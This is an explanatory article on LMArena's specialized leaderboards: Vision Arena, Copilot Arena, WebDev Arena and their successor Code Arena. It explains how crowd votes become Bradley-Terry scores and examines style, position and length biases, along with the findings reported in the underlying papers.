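# Vision Arena, Copilot Arena and WebDev Arena: LMArena's specialized leaderboards

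## How do votes become a ranking, and what did Vision Arena find?

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare AI models by voting. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it in 2023. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Each comparison is called a battle, and the ranking based on all the battles is among the most watched in AI.

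In 2024 the group applied the same method to three narrower kinds of work. The first leaderboard for Vision Arena, which covers questions about images, came out in June. Copilot Arena, a joint project with Carnegie Mellon University, followed late in the year and collected votes on code completions inside an editor. WebDev Arena, where models build small web apps, opened in December. The group has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. On 12 November 2025 it moved the WebDev leaderboard to a successor, Code Arena, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

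Voting is useful because many requests have no answer key. People can vote on answers to both a multiplication problem and a joke, while a static benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known answers, can score only the multiplication. But a vote records what somebody liked, and all three arenas raise the question of how closely that tracks what a model can do.

The rules have changed little since the start. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models' names are hidden count towards the rankings, and the site draws a new pair of models after each vote. Some are unreleased models that developers have entered under code names.

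### From votes to scores

Counting wins would be the obvious way to rank models, and it would be unfair, since a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. The Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, gets round this by giving every competitor a single strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Equal strengths give 50%, and only the difference between the two matters.

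The strengths come out of a logistic regression, which Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, write out in full. Each battle becomes a row X, with +1 for the model on show first, −1 for the other, and 0 for every model that took no part. The outcome Y is 1 if the first model won and 0 if the second did. The computer then looks for the list of strengths β that makes the average of this quantity as small as possible:

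CE(σ(X·β), Y)

σ is the S-shaped curve from the first formula, which turns a difference in strength into a probability. CE, the cross-entropy, is a penalty that is small when the expected winner won and large after an upset. So beating a strong model raises a score more than beating a weak one. The formula has no outcome for a tie, so a tie usually counts as half a win for each side.

The method uses all the votes at once, so the order of the battles makes no difference. Elo, the chess rating system, instead updates ratings after each game. The leaderboard's score column was nevertheless labeled "Elo rating" until June 2024, when Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) renamed it "Arena score" in *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* to end the confusion. The calculation stayed the same.

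An Arena score is a Bradley-Terry strength stretched to look like a chess rating. One unit of strength becomes about 174 points, and the win rate follows from the gap between two scores:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

With a 100-point lead, the exponent is −0.25, so the stronger model should win 64% of battles: 10^−0.25 is 0.562, and 1 divided by 1.562 is 0.64. A 200-point lead means 76%, and a 400-point lead means 91%. (The June 2024 post prints e instead of 10, apparently by mistake; with e, a 100-point lead would mean only 56%.) The 400 and the zero point are both conventions. Adding 50 points to every model's score would change no prediction, so scores from 2024 and 2026 aren't directly comparable.

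Every score also has a confidence interval, the range within which it would plausibly fall if the votes were collected again. For Vision Arena, Chou and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew a new set of battles at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then refit all the strengths, and did this 100 times. The spread of the results gives the interval. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package behind the later leaderboards, computes the intervals directly from a formula instead of resampling.

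Arena now uses these intervals to give each model a "rank spread" next to its rank, and two models count as tied if their spreads overlap. The best rank a model could have is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. On the Vision leaderboard of 13 March 2026, a Google model was first at 1288 ± 8 (Arena, 2026). The intervals of the next three models all reached above 1280, the bottom of the leader's interval, so the leader's spread was 1 to 4.

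Intervals account for luck in the votes, but not for some models getting far more battles than others. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of rating systems that included Bradley-Terry, which Chatbot Arena adopted in December 2023. Bradley-Terry was accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. With uneven numbers, it could overrate new models. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, performed best. Votes per model were fairly even on the first Vision leaderboard, ranging from 2,222 to 5,664, but ranged from 809 to 81,858 in March 2026. Arena-Rank addresses this imbalance directly with a reweighting step for models with few battles.

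### Taking style out of the score

Voters also respond to presentation. A long answer with bold type may beat a short one that is just as good, and plain Bradley-Terry would put the win down to strength. Style control adds a second term to the regression:

CE(σ(X·β + Z·γ), Y)

For each battle, Z holds the normalized differences between the two answers in features such as length and the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. The coefficients γ measure how much each feature affects the vote, and the strengths β measure how well each model does after accounting for those effects. If a model wins because its answers are long, the fit can attribute those wins to γ, which lowers the model's score.

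This correction is sensible, but it covers only the features somebody thought to list. It also can't separate padding from thoroughness, because an answer may be longer because it includes a step the other one left out.

### Vision Arena

Vision Arena tests vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text and answer in text. It has always been part of Chatbot Arena, which picks two VLMs to answer if a user's first message in a battle includes an image, and two text models otherwise. Chou and colleagues thought this would bring in people who had come to chat and would not have looked for an image tool. Lu, Jiang and colleagues had already built a VLM arena with side-by-side voting, described in *WildVision*, but its public data were smaller, with about 45,000 chats and 10,000 battles.

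The first leaderboard drew on 17,429 votes, in more than 60 languages, from 10 to 25 June 2024.

| Model (June 2024) | Arena score | 95% interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1226 | +7/−7 | 3,878 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1209 | +5/−6 | 5,664 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1171 | +10/−6 | 3,851 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1167 | +10/−9 | 3,385 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1084 | +8/−7 | 3,988 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1079 | +6/−8 | 3,846 |
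| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1050 | +6/−8 | 3,953 |
| Llava 1.6 34B | 1014 | +11/−10 | 2,222 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1000 | +10/−7 | 4,071 |

These models are long out of date, but the table is still useful for learning to read the scores. GPT-4o's 17-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was statistically reliable but small, implying that it would win 52% of their battles. Its 226-point lead over Claude 3 Haiku implies a 79% win rate. The order mostly matched the text leaderboard, but the exceptions show that Vision Arena measured something the text votes missed. Chou and colleagues point out, for example, that Claude 3 Opus was well ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash in text but about level with it on images.

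The VisionArena dataset, which the group released later in 2024, provides fuller evidence. It contains 230,000 conversations from February to September 2024, with 73,000 users, 45 models and 138 languages. About 200,000 are chats without votes, and the other 30,000 are battles between 17 models, with votes. The site offered a "random image" button for people who had no picture ready, but the researchers left those conversations out of the battle set so that the rankings would be based on users' own images.

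To test whether anonymous visitors can judge such answers, Chou and colleagues had four PhD students vote as experts on a sample of English-language battles from each pairing of models, which produced 516 labelled responses. The ranking from the students' votes had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the ranking from the visitors' votes. On a smaller set of 100 battles, each labelled by three of the students, visitors and students agreed 72% of the time excluding ties, while the students agreed with one another 77% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 56% and 59%.

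The crowd agrees with experts nearly as much as experts agree among themselves, which suggests that careless voting isn't a serious problem. This is weaker evidence that the winning answers are correct, because the students, like the crowd, voted for the answer they preferred, and nobody in this check marked answers right or wrong. A ranking from 516 labels spread over so many models is also rough.

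### Captions, homework and long answers

The most useful result in the paper comes from splitting the votes by type of request. The researchers had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, sort the prompts into eight overlapping categories, then fitted the style-control regression to each. They also counted "both bad" votes, the ties in which the user says that neither answer was acceptable. Six of the categories line up neatly:

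| Type of request | "Both bad" votes | Length coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 11% | 0.46 |
| Creative writing | 14% | 0.36 |
| Humour | 18% | 0.30 |
| Reading text in an image | 21% | 0.25 |
| Coding | 29% | 0.20 |
| Homework | 31% | 0.19 |

Length counts more on tasks where both models often do an acceptable job. Chou and colleagues suspect that it mattered in captioning because VLMs were already good at it. If both descriptions name the main subject and get the scene right, the user has little except style to choose between them. In 2024, models often got homework problems wrong, so a correct solution could stand out whatever its length.

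Converted to Arena points, one unit of extra length on the paper's normalized scale was worth about 80 points in captioning and 33 in homework. By comparison, 55 points separated first place from third on the June leaderboard. Requests to identify an object or a person break the pattern in the table: length mattered least there (a coefficient of 0.17), even though users rejected both answers less often than in coding. Users instead rewarded specificity, which the researchers measured by counting the named entities in a response.

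Style control changed some models' rankings considerably. InternVL2, the top open model in the battle data, and Reka Flash both dropped in most categories, while Claude 3 Haiku and the small open model MiniCPM rose. This is because the models' answers differed in length. On the same 500 prompts, InternVL2's answers averaged 515 tokens (word fragments), GPT-4o's 316 and Claude 3 Haiku's 155. Chou and colleagues raise the possibility of "preference hacking", in which developers train models to give long, well-formatted answers because voters like them. Output length alone can't establish that anyone did this on purpose. But a developer who chose a VLM in 2024 based on InternVL2's raw rank would have been relying on a rank that partly reflected verbosity.

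People make different requests in battles than in direct chats, where they pick a model by name. Battles had more humour, captioning and creative writing, while direct chats had more homework, code and diagrams. The researchers guess that direct chat attracted people who wanted free help from expensive models with their daily tasks. If so, the votes over-represented the kinds of request where length matters most, which would be another reason the overall ranking favoured style.

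In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles, and in May it began counting those votes. Arena reports that they come with longer queries, harder prompts and more coding. They also introduced two new biases, one favouring the answer on the left and the other favouring models from the same company as the model the user had been talking to. Arena controls for both as it does for style, by adding a term for each to the regression. LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories* describes leaderboards that apply the same method to a single type of request, such as captioning or creative writing.

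The "both bad" votes also helped show what VLMs could not do. The researchers searched for images on which most or all of the leading models had failed. In one case, a user asked which line on a transit map connected two stations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the Bullet line, GPT-4o the Midnight line and Gemini 1.5 Pro the Sunrise line, all of which were wrong. A ranking can only put such answers in order. Without the "both bad" option, a failure like this would look like any other tie.

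### A cheaper copy of the ranking, and a training set

A new model needs days or weeks of votes before its score settles, which is too slow for a developer comparing a dozen variants. Chou and colleagues built VisionArena-Bench, a set of 500 prompts, as an automatic substitute for voting. They chose the prompts by grouping single-turn English conversations by topic and sampling evenly from the groups. The model under test answers each prompt, and GPT-4o compares its answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo on a five-point scale. GPT-4o judges every pair twice, with the positions swapped, to cancel any preference for the first answer. The same Bradley-Terry model used for human votes then converts these judgments into scores.

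Across 16 models, VisionArena-Bench's ranking had a rank correlation of 97.3% with the live leaderboard of 23 October 2024, compared with 80.2% for WildVision-Bench, the WildVision project's equivalent. Some of that advantage arises because VisionArena-Bench takes its prompts from the same site whose ranking it predicts. The 16 models also ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes them easier to rank than models of similar strength. At the top, the benchmark placed GPT-4o just ahead of an experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro, with overlapping intervals, but the two swapped places when Claude 3 Sonnet replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the comparison model. The benchmark is good enough for a quick check of roughly where a new model stands, though it still predicts the public's preferences, including the habits that shape them.

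In the last experiment, the researchers fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 vision model on 100,000 of the conversations users had with 16 strong models. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on 100,000 examples from Llava-Instruct, an older training set. They also compared the results with Meta's official Instruct version, which was trained on more than 3 million examples.

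| Llama 3.2 11B, by training data | WildVision-Bench (preference) | MMMU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 arena chats | 56.9 | 43.0 |
| 100,000 Llava-Instruct examples | 10.4 | 27.9 |
| Meta's Instruct version | 47.2 | 50.7 |

The model trained on arena chats easily outperformed the one trained on the older data. It scored higher than Meta's version on the preference benchmark with about a thirtieth of the data, but nearly eight points lower on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge across many subjects. It also scored lower (45.2 against 48.6) on HallusionBench, which checks whether models misread images or make things up about them.

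These chats carried no votes, so the small model learned by copying how stronger models answer real users. This made it better liked than Meta's version but not as knowledgeable, so a ranking by preference alone would have put the two in the wrong order for anyone who needed the knowledge.

### The leaderboard since 2024

On 6 October 2025, LMArena's *Vision Arena* (2025) listed 532,681 votes on 79 models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro (1241) and a version of ChatGPT-4o (1234) sharing first place. By 13 March 2026 the leaderboard had grown to 694,202 votes on 102 models, and Google held four of the top five places. CodeSOTA's *AI Vision Arena*, an aggregator's copy of the ranking, lists Gemini 3 Pro first. The best openly licensed model, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was tenth with a score of 1245. It was 43 points behind the leader and was predicted to win 44% of battles against it.

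In September 2025, after a popular Google image generator had drawn many users to the site, LMArena noticed people in Vision Arena asking for images from models that could only produce text. It used a language model to find those battles and removed them from the ranking.

The March ranking is now out of date. Arena added GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to the Vision leaderboard on 13 September 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 9 October. The text leaderboard is still far larger. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 votes on 427 text models, about thirteen times as many votes as Vision Arena had in March. Gemini 4 Carbon was in the lead.

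## Which code completions did programmers prefer in Copilot Arena?

Unlike Vision Arena, whose voters went to a website to compare models, Copilot Arena collected votes from programmers while they worked. It was a free extension for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a popular code editor, and it suggested code as the user typed, like GitHub Copilot. Two graduate students, Wayne Chi and Valerie Chen, led the project and launched it in September 2024, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Copilot Arena Helps Rank Real-World LLM Coding Abilities*. The models they ranked are now long out of date.

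### Voting with the Tab key

A battle began when the programmer stopped typing for half a second. The extension sent the code in the current file to two models, and each wrote a completion at the cursor. Both completions appeared in the editor as faint text, one above the other. Tab inserted the top one and Shift-Tab the bottom one. The programmer could reject both by continuing to type. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted each accepted completion as a vote for the model that wrote it. Users saw the two models' names afterwards.

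The extension ordered the two completions randomly, so each model was equally likely to appear on top. It also waited until both completions were ready before showing them, because people might otherwise have voted for whichever came first.

Copilot Arena had no button for a tie or for "both bad". A programmer who ignored two useless completions cast no vote, so the ranking leaves out cases where both models failed. Vision Arena did record those cases.

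Programmers ignored the completions far more often than they chose one. Over three months the extension served 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, about one vote for every 390 suggestions. The true voting rate may be higher. LMArena's *Copilot Arena's Initial Leaderboard, Insights, and a New Prompting Method*, from the project's early weeks, reports 100,000 completions for 10,000 battles. The two completion counts probably measure different things, and the 4.5 million may include completions that nobody saw because the user had kept typing.

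### Cutting the wait

Users were less likely to accept either completion the longer they had to wait. Both completions appeared together, so users had to wait for the slower model. Many of the models ran on services that their providers had not built for speed.

Chi and colleagues therefore stopped drawing pairs evenly. From past data they estimated how long each pair took, using a log-normal distribution, which allows for the occasional very slow response. They gave every pair of models i and j a weight θ and drew pairs with this probability:

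P(i, j) = e^(θ_ij/τ) / (the sum of e^(θ_kl/τ) over all pairs k, l)

The team optimized the weights to minimize the expected wait, which favours fast pairs. The temperature τ controls how strongly they are favoured. With a low τ, nearly all battles go to the fastest pairs, and the slow models can barely be ranked. With a very high τ, all 45 pairs of the ten models are about equally likely, so the wait gets no shorter. The team chose values between 5 and 10, and the median wait fell from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. Every model still got at least 2,000 votes.

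### Teaching chat models to fill a gap

Programmers often add code in the middle of a file, where a completion has to fit the code before and after the cursor. Some code models, including DeepSeek Coder and Codestral, learn this skill, called infilling, in training. Chat models such as GPT-4o learn to write from left to right, and in early tests their completions were close to unusable. The logic was usually fine, but the models repeated existing code or got the format wrong. One completion by GPT-4o mini left the line "balance = balance += op" in the file, which isn't valid Python.

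The solution was to let the models repeat themselves. The prompt told each chat model to begin with a piece of the code before the cursor and end with a piece of the code after it. Software then deleted whatever matched the existing file and kept the new part in the middle. Chi and colleagues tested this on 1,640 infilling problems, counting how often the finished program passed its tests at the first attempt:

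| Model | Ordinary prompt | Repeat, then trim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.1% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.0% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 16.9% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25.4% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.4% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.9% | 42.9% |

These figures are for one way of laying out the prompt. Across four layouts and nine models, the method helped in 93% of cases.

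It's less clear that the trimming method put every model on an equal footing. When Chi and colleagues used it to run DeepSeek Coder as a chat model, the model's strength was 0.06, against 0.07 with its built-in infilling. That is reassuring, though the first figure rests on few votes and has an interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The results for Qwen 2.5 Coder are less reassuring. On the last public leaderboard, LMArena's *Copilot Arena* (29 May 2025), it scored 998 with built-in infilling and 950 as a chat model, and the intervals don't overlap. The two entries may differ in more than the prompting, but the 48-point gap is more than half the distance between the top and bottom of that leaderboard, and the paper's ranking included only the chat version.

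### Three tiers

The strengths below come from the Bradley-Terry model, with Codestral fixed at zero. The last column gives each model's median response time in the autumn of 2024, from LMArena's first leaderboard, which didn't yet include Qwen.

| Model | Strength | 95% interval | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder | 0.07 | 0.04 to 0.10 | 2.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 | 2.29 |
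| Codestral | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.02 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.04 | −0.07 to −0.01 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.04 | −0.06 to −0.01 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.05 | −0.08 to −0.02 | 1.44 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.03 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.07 | −0.10 to −0.04 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | −0.13 | −0.16 to −0.10 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.15 | −0.19 to −0.12 | 0.74 |

Chi and colleagues group the models into three tiers. DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lead the first tier, with Codestral close behind. The next five are too close to separate, and Qwen and GPT-4o mini are clearly at the bottom.

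The two favourites were also the two slowest, but their slowness did not count against them because the extension hid the difference in speed. A normal coding tool shows one completion as soon as it is ready, and in Copilot Arena's data, people accepted fewer completions when they had to wait. Someone choosing a model for such a tool in 2024 might have done better with Codestral, which took less than half as long.

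### Was this a different skill from the one benchmarks test?

Chi and colleagues found little correlation between Copilot Arena's ranking and those from three static benchmarks, LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.10. These benchmarks check mostly short Python programs against tests. The correlation was higher with Chatbot Arena, at 0.48 for its general ranking and 0.62 for its ranking on coding questions. Chi and colleagues conclude that human votes probably reflect something the benchmarks don't measure.

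These correlations are weak evidence because each is based on only eight to ten models. By the standard approximation, a correlation of 0.62 across ten models has a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 0.9, and a correlation of 0.10 has one from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the two intervals mostly overlap. Five of the ten models were also nearly tied, so their order was partly due to chance, which tends to lower the correlation with any other measure.

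The requests themselves are better evidence. The median file in Copilot Arena had about 1,600 characters of code, and one in twenty had more than 18,000. The median problem in HumanEval, a classic coding benchmark, has 400. Copilot Arena's users worked in 103 programming languages, and only 18% of the code was algorithm design, the main subject of coding competitions. In Chatbot Arena, only 40% of coding questions included any code to work on, and 2.6% involved infilling.

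To see whether this mattered, Chi and colleagues split the votes in several ways and counted how many head-to-head win rates shifted by more than 16.6 percentage points.

| Split | Win rates that shifted |
|---|---|
| Front-end and back-end work vs algorithms | 31.1% |
| Long vs short files | 17.8% |
| Infilling vs adding code at the end | 15.6% |
| Other languages vs Python | 6.7% |

So a model that was good at Python was usually good at other languages too, but a model that was good at algorithm puzzles could be noticeably worse at building a web page or a server. Chance exaggerates the difference between 31% and 7%, though it probably doesn't explain most of it. Each pair of models got about 258 votes on average, with fewer than 50 on algorithm problems, and a win rate from 50 votes can easily be off by 14 points through luck. Python made up 49% of the data, so that split had well over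 100 votes on each side and was less affected by chance.

Chi and colleagues suspect that small models had seen too many benchmark-style problems in training. Their clearest example is Qwen, which did worse on front-end and back-end work, on long files and outside Python. The suspicion is reasonable, but Qwen's low rank is also the rank most likely to be due to the prompting method. Llama 3.1 405B, by far the largest of the open models, also did worse on front-end and back-end work, so size can't be the whole explanation.

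### The top completion won 86% of the time

According to the paper's appendix, users who accepted a completion chose the top one 86% of the time, up from 82% in the first month.

Random order keeps the comparison fair, since every model is on top about half the time. But a user who takes the top completion regardless of what it contains is in effect choosing between the models at random, which pulls every win rate towards 50%.

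The best and worst models were 0.22 apart in strength. The paper's formula, which uses powers of e, converts that gap to a win rate of only 55% for the best model against the worst. This is probably too low. On LMArena's May 2025 leaderboard, the same two models were 85 points apart. A gap of 0.22 would equal 88 points if the strengths were in powers of 10, but only 38 if they were in powers of e. The published strengths therefore seem to be in powers of 10, and the best model would beat the worst in about 62% of battles.

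If being on top gives every completion the same bonus, that bonus must be ln(0.86/0.14), or about 1.8 in log-odds, for two equally good models to split 86 to 14. A model that wins 62% of its battles overall would then win 94% of them from the top position and 30% from the bottom. Without the bonus, it would win 73%. Under this assumption, the real gap between the best and worst models was about 170 Arena points, twice what the leaderboard showed.

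The answer changes if people took the top completion without looking at the other in 72% of cases and compared the two properly in the other 28%. That would also give the top completion an 86% share, but the better model would then have to win more than 90% of the votes in which people compared the two. The order of the models is the same under both assumptions, but the size of the gaps is unknown. Chi and colleagues could have estimated a uniform bonus by adding a single constant to their regression, as Arena did in 2026 for its own left-hand bias, but they didn't include one.

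The Copilot Arena paper argues that users didn't choose automatically, because they took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top completion and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one, longer than a reflexive press of Tab would take. These times show that users were reading, but not that they were comparing, since 6 seconds is enough to read the top completion and accept it without looking at the other. The paper's data suggest that this is what happened. Users who chose the bottom completion took longer when the two were similar, as they would if they were looking for differences, but similarity made no difference to the time when they chose the top one.

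Chi and colleagues also refitted the ranking with style control, which adjusted for response length and speed. Longer completions won somewhat more often, but the three tiers stayed the same and only a few models in the middle changed places. Length therefore doesn't explain the tiers. The refit did not adjust for the position habit.

### What happened to Copilot Arena

By April 2025, the extension had more than 11,000 downloads and 25,000 battles. Chi and colleagues report that Mistral had used it to test a new Codestral before release, and that the startup Inception had done the same with Mercury Coder. The leaderboard's last update, on 29 May 2025, covered 32,101 votes and 14 models, six of which shared first place. The old and new versions of Codestral both scored 1001, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly behind the June version. Either the updates had done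 little for code completion or the votes were too noisy to show an improvement.

After that the project faded out, apparently without an announcement. Arena's record of leaderboard changes from July 2025 to October 2026 doesn't mention it, and by late 2026 Arena's menu had no Copilot entry.

Copilot Arena's ranking shows which models were good at completing a line or block of code at the cursor, a skill that matters much less now than it did in 2024. Such completions are now a small part of how models write code, and people increasingly give a whole task to an agent that edits files and runs programs by itself. GitHub (2026) described five releases of VS Code, the editor Copilot Arena ran in, as steps towards "agentic development", with agents working on longer tasks.

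Copilot Arena also let users highlight code, type an instruction and choose between two edited versions. The leaderboard for these edits had about 3,000 votes on six models, and Arena reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the clear winner. Llama 3.1 405B, which ranked mid-table for completions, lost most of its battles against every other model. Users tended to prefer longer completions but shorter edits, though the preference for shorter edits may only reflect that the better models wrote less.

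*EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team, turned requests of this kind into a test with right answers. The team started with 2,672 edits that 458 users had accepted in a VS Code extension. The extension was almost certainly Copilot Arena, since the median highlighted passage (138 tokens) and the typical file (about 4,500 tokens) match Arena's figures for its edit feature. Removing near-duplicates, trivial requests and everything outside Python and JavaScript left about 470 problems. Five programmers wrote reliable tests for 109 of them, and translation into other human languages brought the total to 540.

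The instructions are much messier than those in a typical benchmark. Some users wrote "fix this", and others pasted only an error message. A model often has to work out what the person wants from the highlighted code and the cursor position. Varying the amount of this context changed success rates by up to 11%. Of the 40 models tested in 2025, only Claude Sonnet 4 solved more than 60% of the problems, with 64.8%.

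This benchmark can score a new model in one run, without waiting for votes. Its tests also show whether an edit worked, which can't be determined from a programmer pressing Tab.

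## What did WebDev Arena and its successor, Code Arena, measure?

In WebDev Arena, models wrote complete web apps and users tried them before voting, so voters could see for themselves whether the code ran.

### One request, from prompt to vote

*WebDev Arena*, by Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues, reports that users sent "Build a game of chess", one of the sample requests on the home page, 3,154 times in the early data.

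The site picked two models and gave both the same system prompt, standing instructions added to the user's request. The prompt told each model that it was an expert front-end engineer and a great designer, and promised a $1 million tip for good work. The model had to write a single React component in TypeScript and style it with Tailwind. React is a library for building interactive pages, TypeScript is JavaScript with type checking, and Tailwind is a collection of ready-made styles. All the code had to fit in one file, which went into a prepared project using Next.js, a React framework.

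The model also had to return its work as JSON, a text format that other programs can read. The JSON had separate fields for a plan, a title, any extra software packages the app needed, the command to install them and the code. Some models had no built-in way to produce output in a fixed format, so they wrote their code freely and a small OpenAI model converted it to JSON.

Each app ran in its own virtual machine (an isolated computer simulated in software) provided by the company E2B. A machine started in about 150 milliseconds, and the isolation kept faulty code in one app from affecting anything else. The user then saw two chess games side by side, could play both, and voted for one, a tie or "both bad".

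Such a vote reflects only what the user noticed. Someone who plays four moves in a chess app will see whether the pieces move and whether the board looks good, but probably won't find out whether castling works. An automatic test could check castling every time. Voters also didn't have to read the code, so an app with messy code could still win.

Half of the requests had 11 tokens or fewer, only enough for a prompt like "build a simple chess game". The model had to choose whether to add features such as a clock, a move history or a computer opponent, so votes partly depended on whether voters liked those choices.

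The fixed setup also narrowed the test. In *WebDev Arena*, a blog post about the launch, the programmer Simon Willison called the arena "actually a React, TypeScript and Tailwind benchmark". Vichare and colleagues acknowledge that the arena left out other front-end frameworks, such as Vue and Svelte, and server-side ones, such as Django and Rails. They add that real projects rarely fit in one file.

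### What the votes showed in early 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first in early 2025, with an average win rate of 76%. Its score of 1363 was 117 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which means it would win about 66% of battles between the two. DeepSeek R1 was third with 1205.

On WebDev Arena, Llama 3.1 405B finished last, 551 points below the leader, while fewer than 100 points separated the top and bottom of Copilot Arena's final leaderboard. The two arenas ranked different models, but a model also has many more chances to fail when it builds a whole app than when it writes a few lines at the cursor. Vichare and colleagues name Llama 3.1 as the main source of apps with buggy code or missing packages.

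Users found it easier to choose a winner than they did in Chatbot Arena:

| Where | First model won | Second model won | Ordinary tie | "Both bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebDev Arena | 36.6% | 37% | 7.8% | 18% |
| Chatbot Arena | 34% | 34% | 16% | 16% |

Ties of both kinds made up 26% of WebDev Arena's votes. Vichare and colleagues give 35% for Chatbot Arena, although the tie shares in their table add up to 32%. Models in WebDev Arena won almost equally often on either side of the screen, so position affected votes far less than in Copilot Arena.

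About seven in ten of WebDev Arena's ties were "both bad" votes. Often an app hadn't run at all, because the model had used a package that didn't exist, failed to import one or written code that wouldn't compile. A weak chat answer can still be read, but a web app that doesn't compile shows only a blank screen or an error message. The "both bad" votes are therefore some of the best evidence about capability in the data, but the score makes little use of them because they normally count like any other tie.

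Vichare and colleagues sorted the requests into 11 broad groups. The largest were website design (15.3%), games (12.1%) and clones of existing products (11.6%). Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the weakest models at games but did much better elsewhere. DeepSeek R1 was better at job boards than at portfolio sites, but that difference could easily be luck, because the narrowest groups must have had few votes per model.

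More seriously, many people had clicked a sample request instead of writing their own. The five most common samples came up about 16,000 times in total: a clone of a code editor (4,189), a WhatsApp clone (3,385), the chess game (3,154), a clone of the news site Hacker News (2,740) and a Twitter profile page (2,544). A ranking based on these requests might have mainly shown which model was best at a handful of famous designs.

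The sample requests had not determined the order of the models. To check this, Vichare and colleagues removed duplicate requests, which cut the votes from 103,096 to 61,473, and fitted the ranking again. The top three stayed in the same order. The biggest change near the top was an early version of Grok 3 falling from fourth to seventh, but the models ranked fourth to seventh were then within nine points of one another.

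The popular requests may have exaggerated the gaps, though, because they probably separated strong models from weak ones slightly more than other requests did. The distance between first and last place shrank from 551 points to 512, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o fell from 399 to 347. Vichare and colleagues attribute the score changes mainly to having less data, but less data should make scores noisier without systematically pulling the best and worst models together.

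### How much did the JSON format matter?

Vichare and colleagues also tested whether requiring JSON output hurt models' performance by entering four models in the arena twice, once with the requirement and once without it. The table shows the results, and its last column gives the difference between the same pairs on the full leaderboard of 103,096 votes.

| Model | With JSON | Without JSON | Gain | Gain on full leaderboard |
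|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1037 | 1126 | +89 | +75 |
| o3-mini | 1106 | 1130 | +24 | +10 |
| o3-mini-high | 1153 | 1169 | +16 | −9 |
| o1 | 1053 | 1066 | +13 | +5 |

For Gemini, the exponent in the win-rate formula is −89/400, or −0.22. Ten to that power is 0.60, and 1 divided by 1.60 is 0.625, so Gemini without JSON would beat Gemini with JSON in about 62% of battles. For o1, the 13-point gain gives a win rate of only 52%.

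The smallest gain in Vichare and colleagues' chart is o1's 13 points, although they describe o3-mini-high's 16 as the smallest. Their claim that all four gains are statistically significant is also too strong. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on o1's gain is about 14 points, which is larger than the gain. The margin for o3-mini-high is 15.5 points, so its gain is only just significant.

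The full leaderboard weakens the general claim further. On it, o3-mini-high did slightly worse without JSON, and o1 and o3-mini gained little. Only Gemini gained a lot both times. Its version without JSON had just 405 votes, so the gain has a range of roughly 56 to 121 points, but even 56 points is a substantial difference.

The post doesn't establish why Gemini's results suffered so much. Code inside JSON needs special characters in place of line breaks and quotation marks, which gives a model more chances to make mistakes. The system prompt printed in the post also instructed models to return only React code, which conflicts with a format that includes a plan and a title. If Gemini's code went through the small OpenAI model for conversion, that model's mistakes would have counted against Gemini too.

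A WebDev Arena score measured a model together with its setup, including whether the model had to return JSON. On the full leaderboard, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking ranked 15th with the JSON requirement and 9th without it. The leaderboard also mixed the two setups. The early Grok 3 had only an entry labeled as without JSON, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a single entry that lacked this label. Gemini's lower entry would have misled a developer who planned to use the model without the JSON requirement.

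### What Code Arena changed

By late 2025, models could work as agents instead of having to write an app in one go. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* introduced Code Arena, which replaced WebDev Arena's setup with one designed for agents.

In Code Arena, a model can create, read and edit files and run commands. For a chess game, it might put the rules in one file and the board in another, then run the app and fix any errors. The user watches the model build the app and can ask for changes. The site records every action and saves the session so the user can return to it or share the result through a link.

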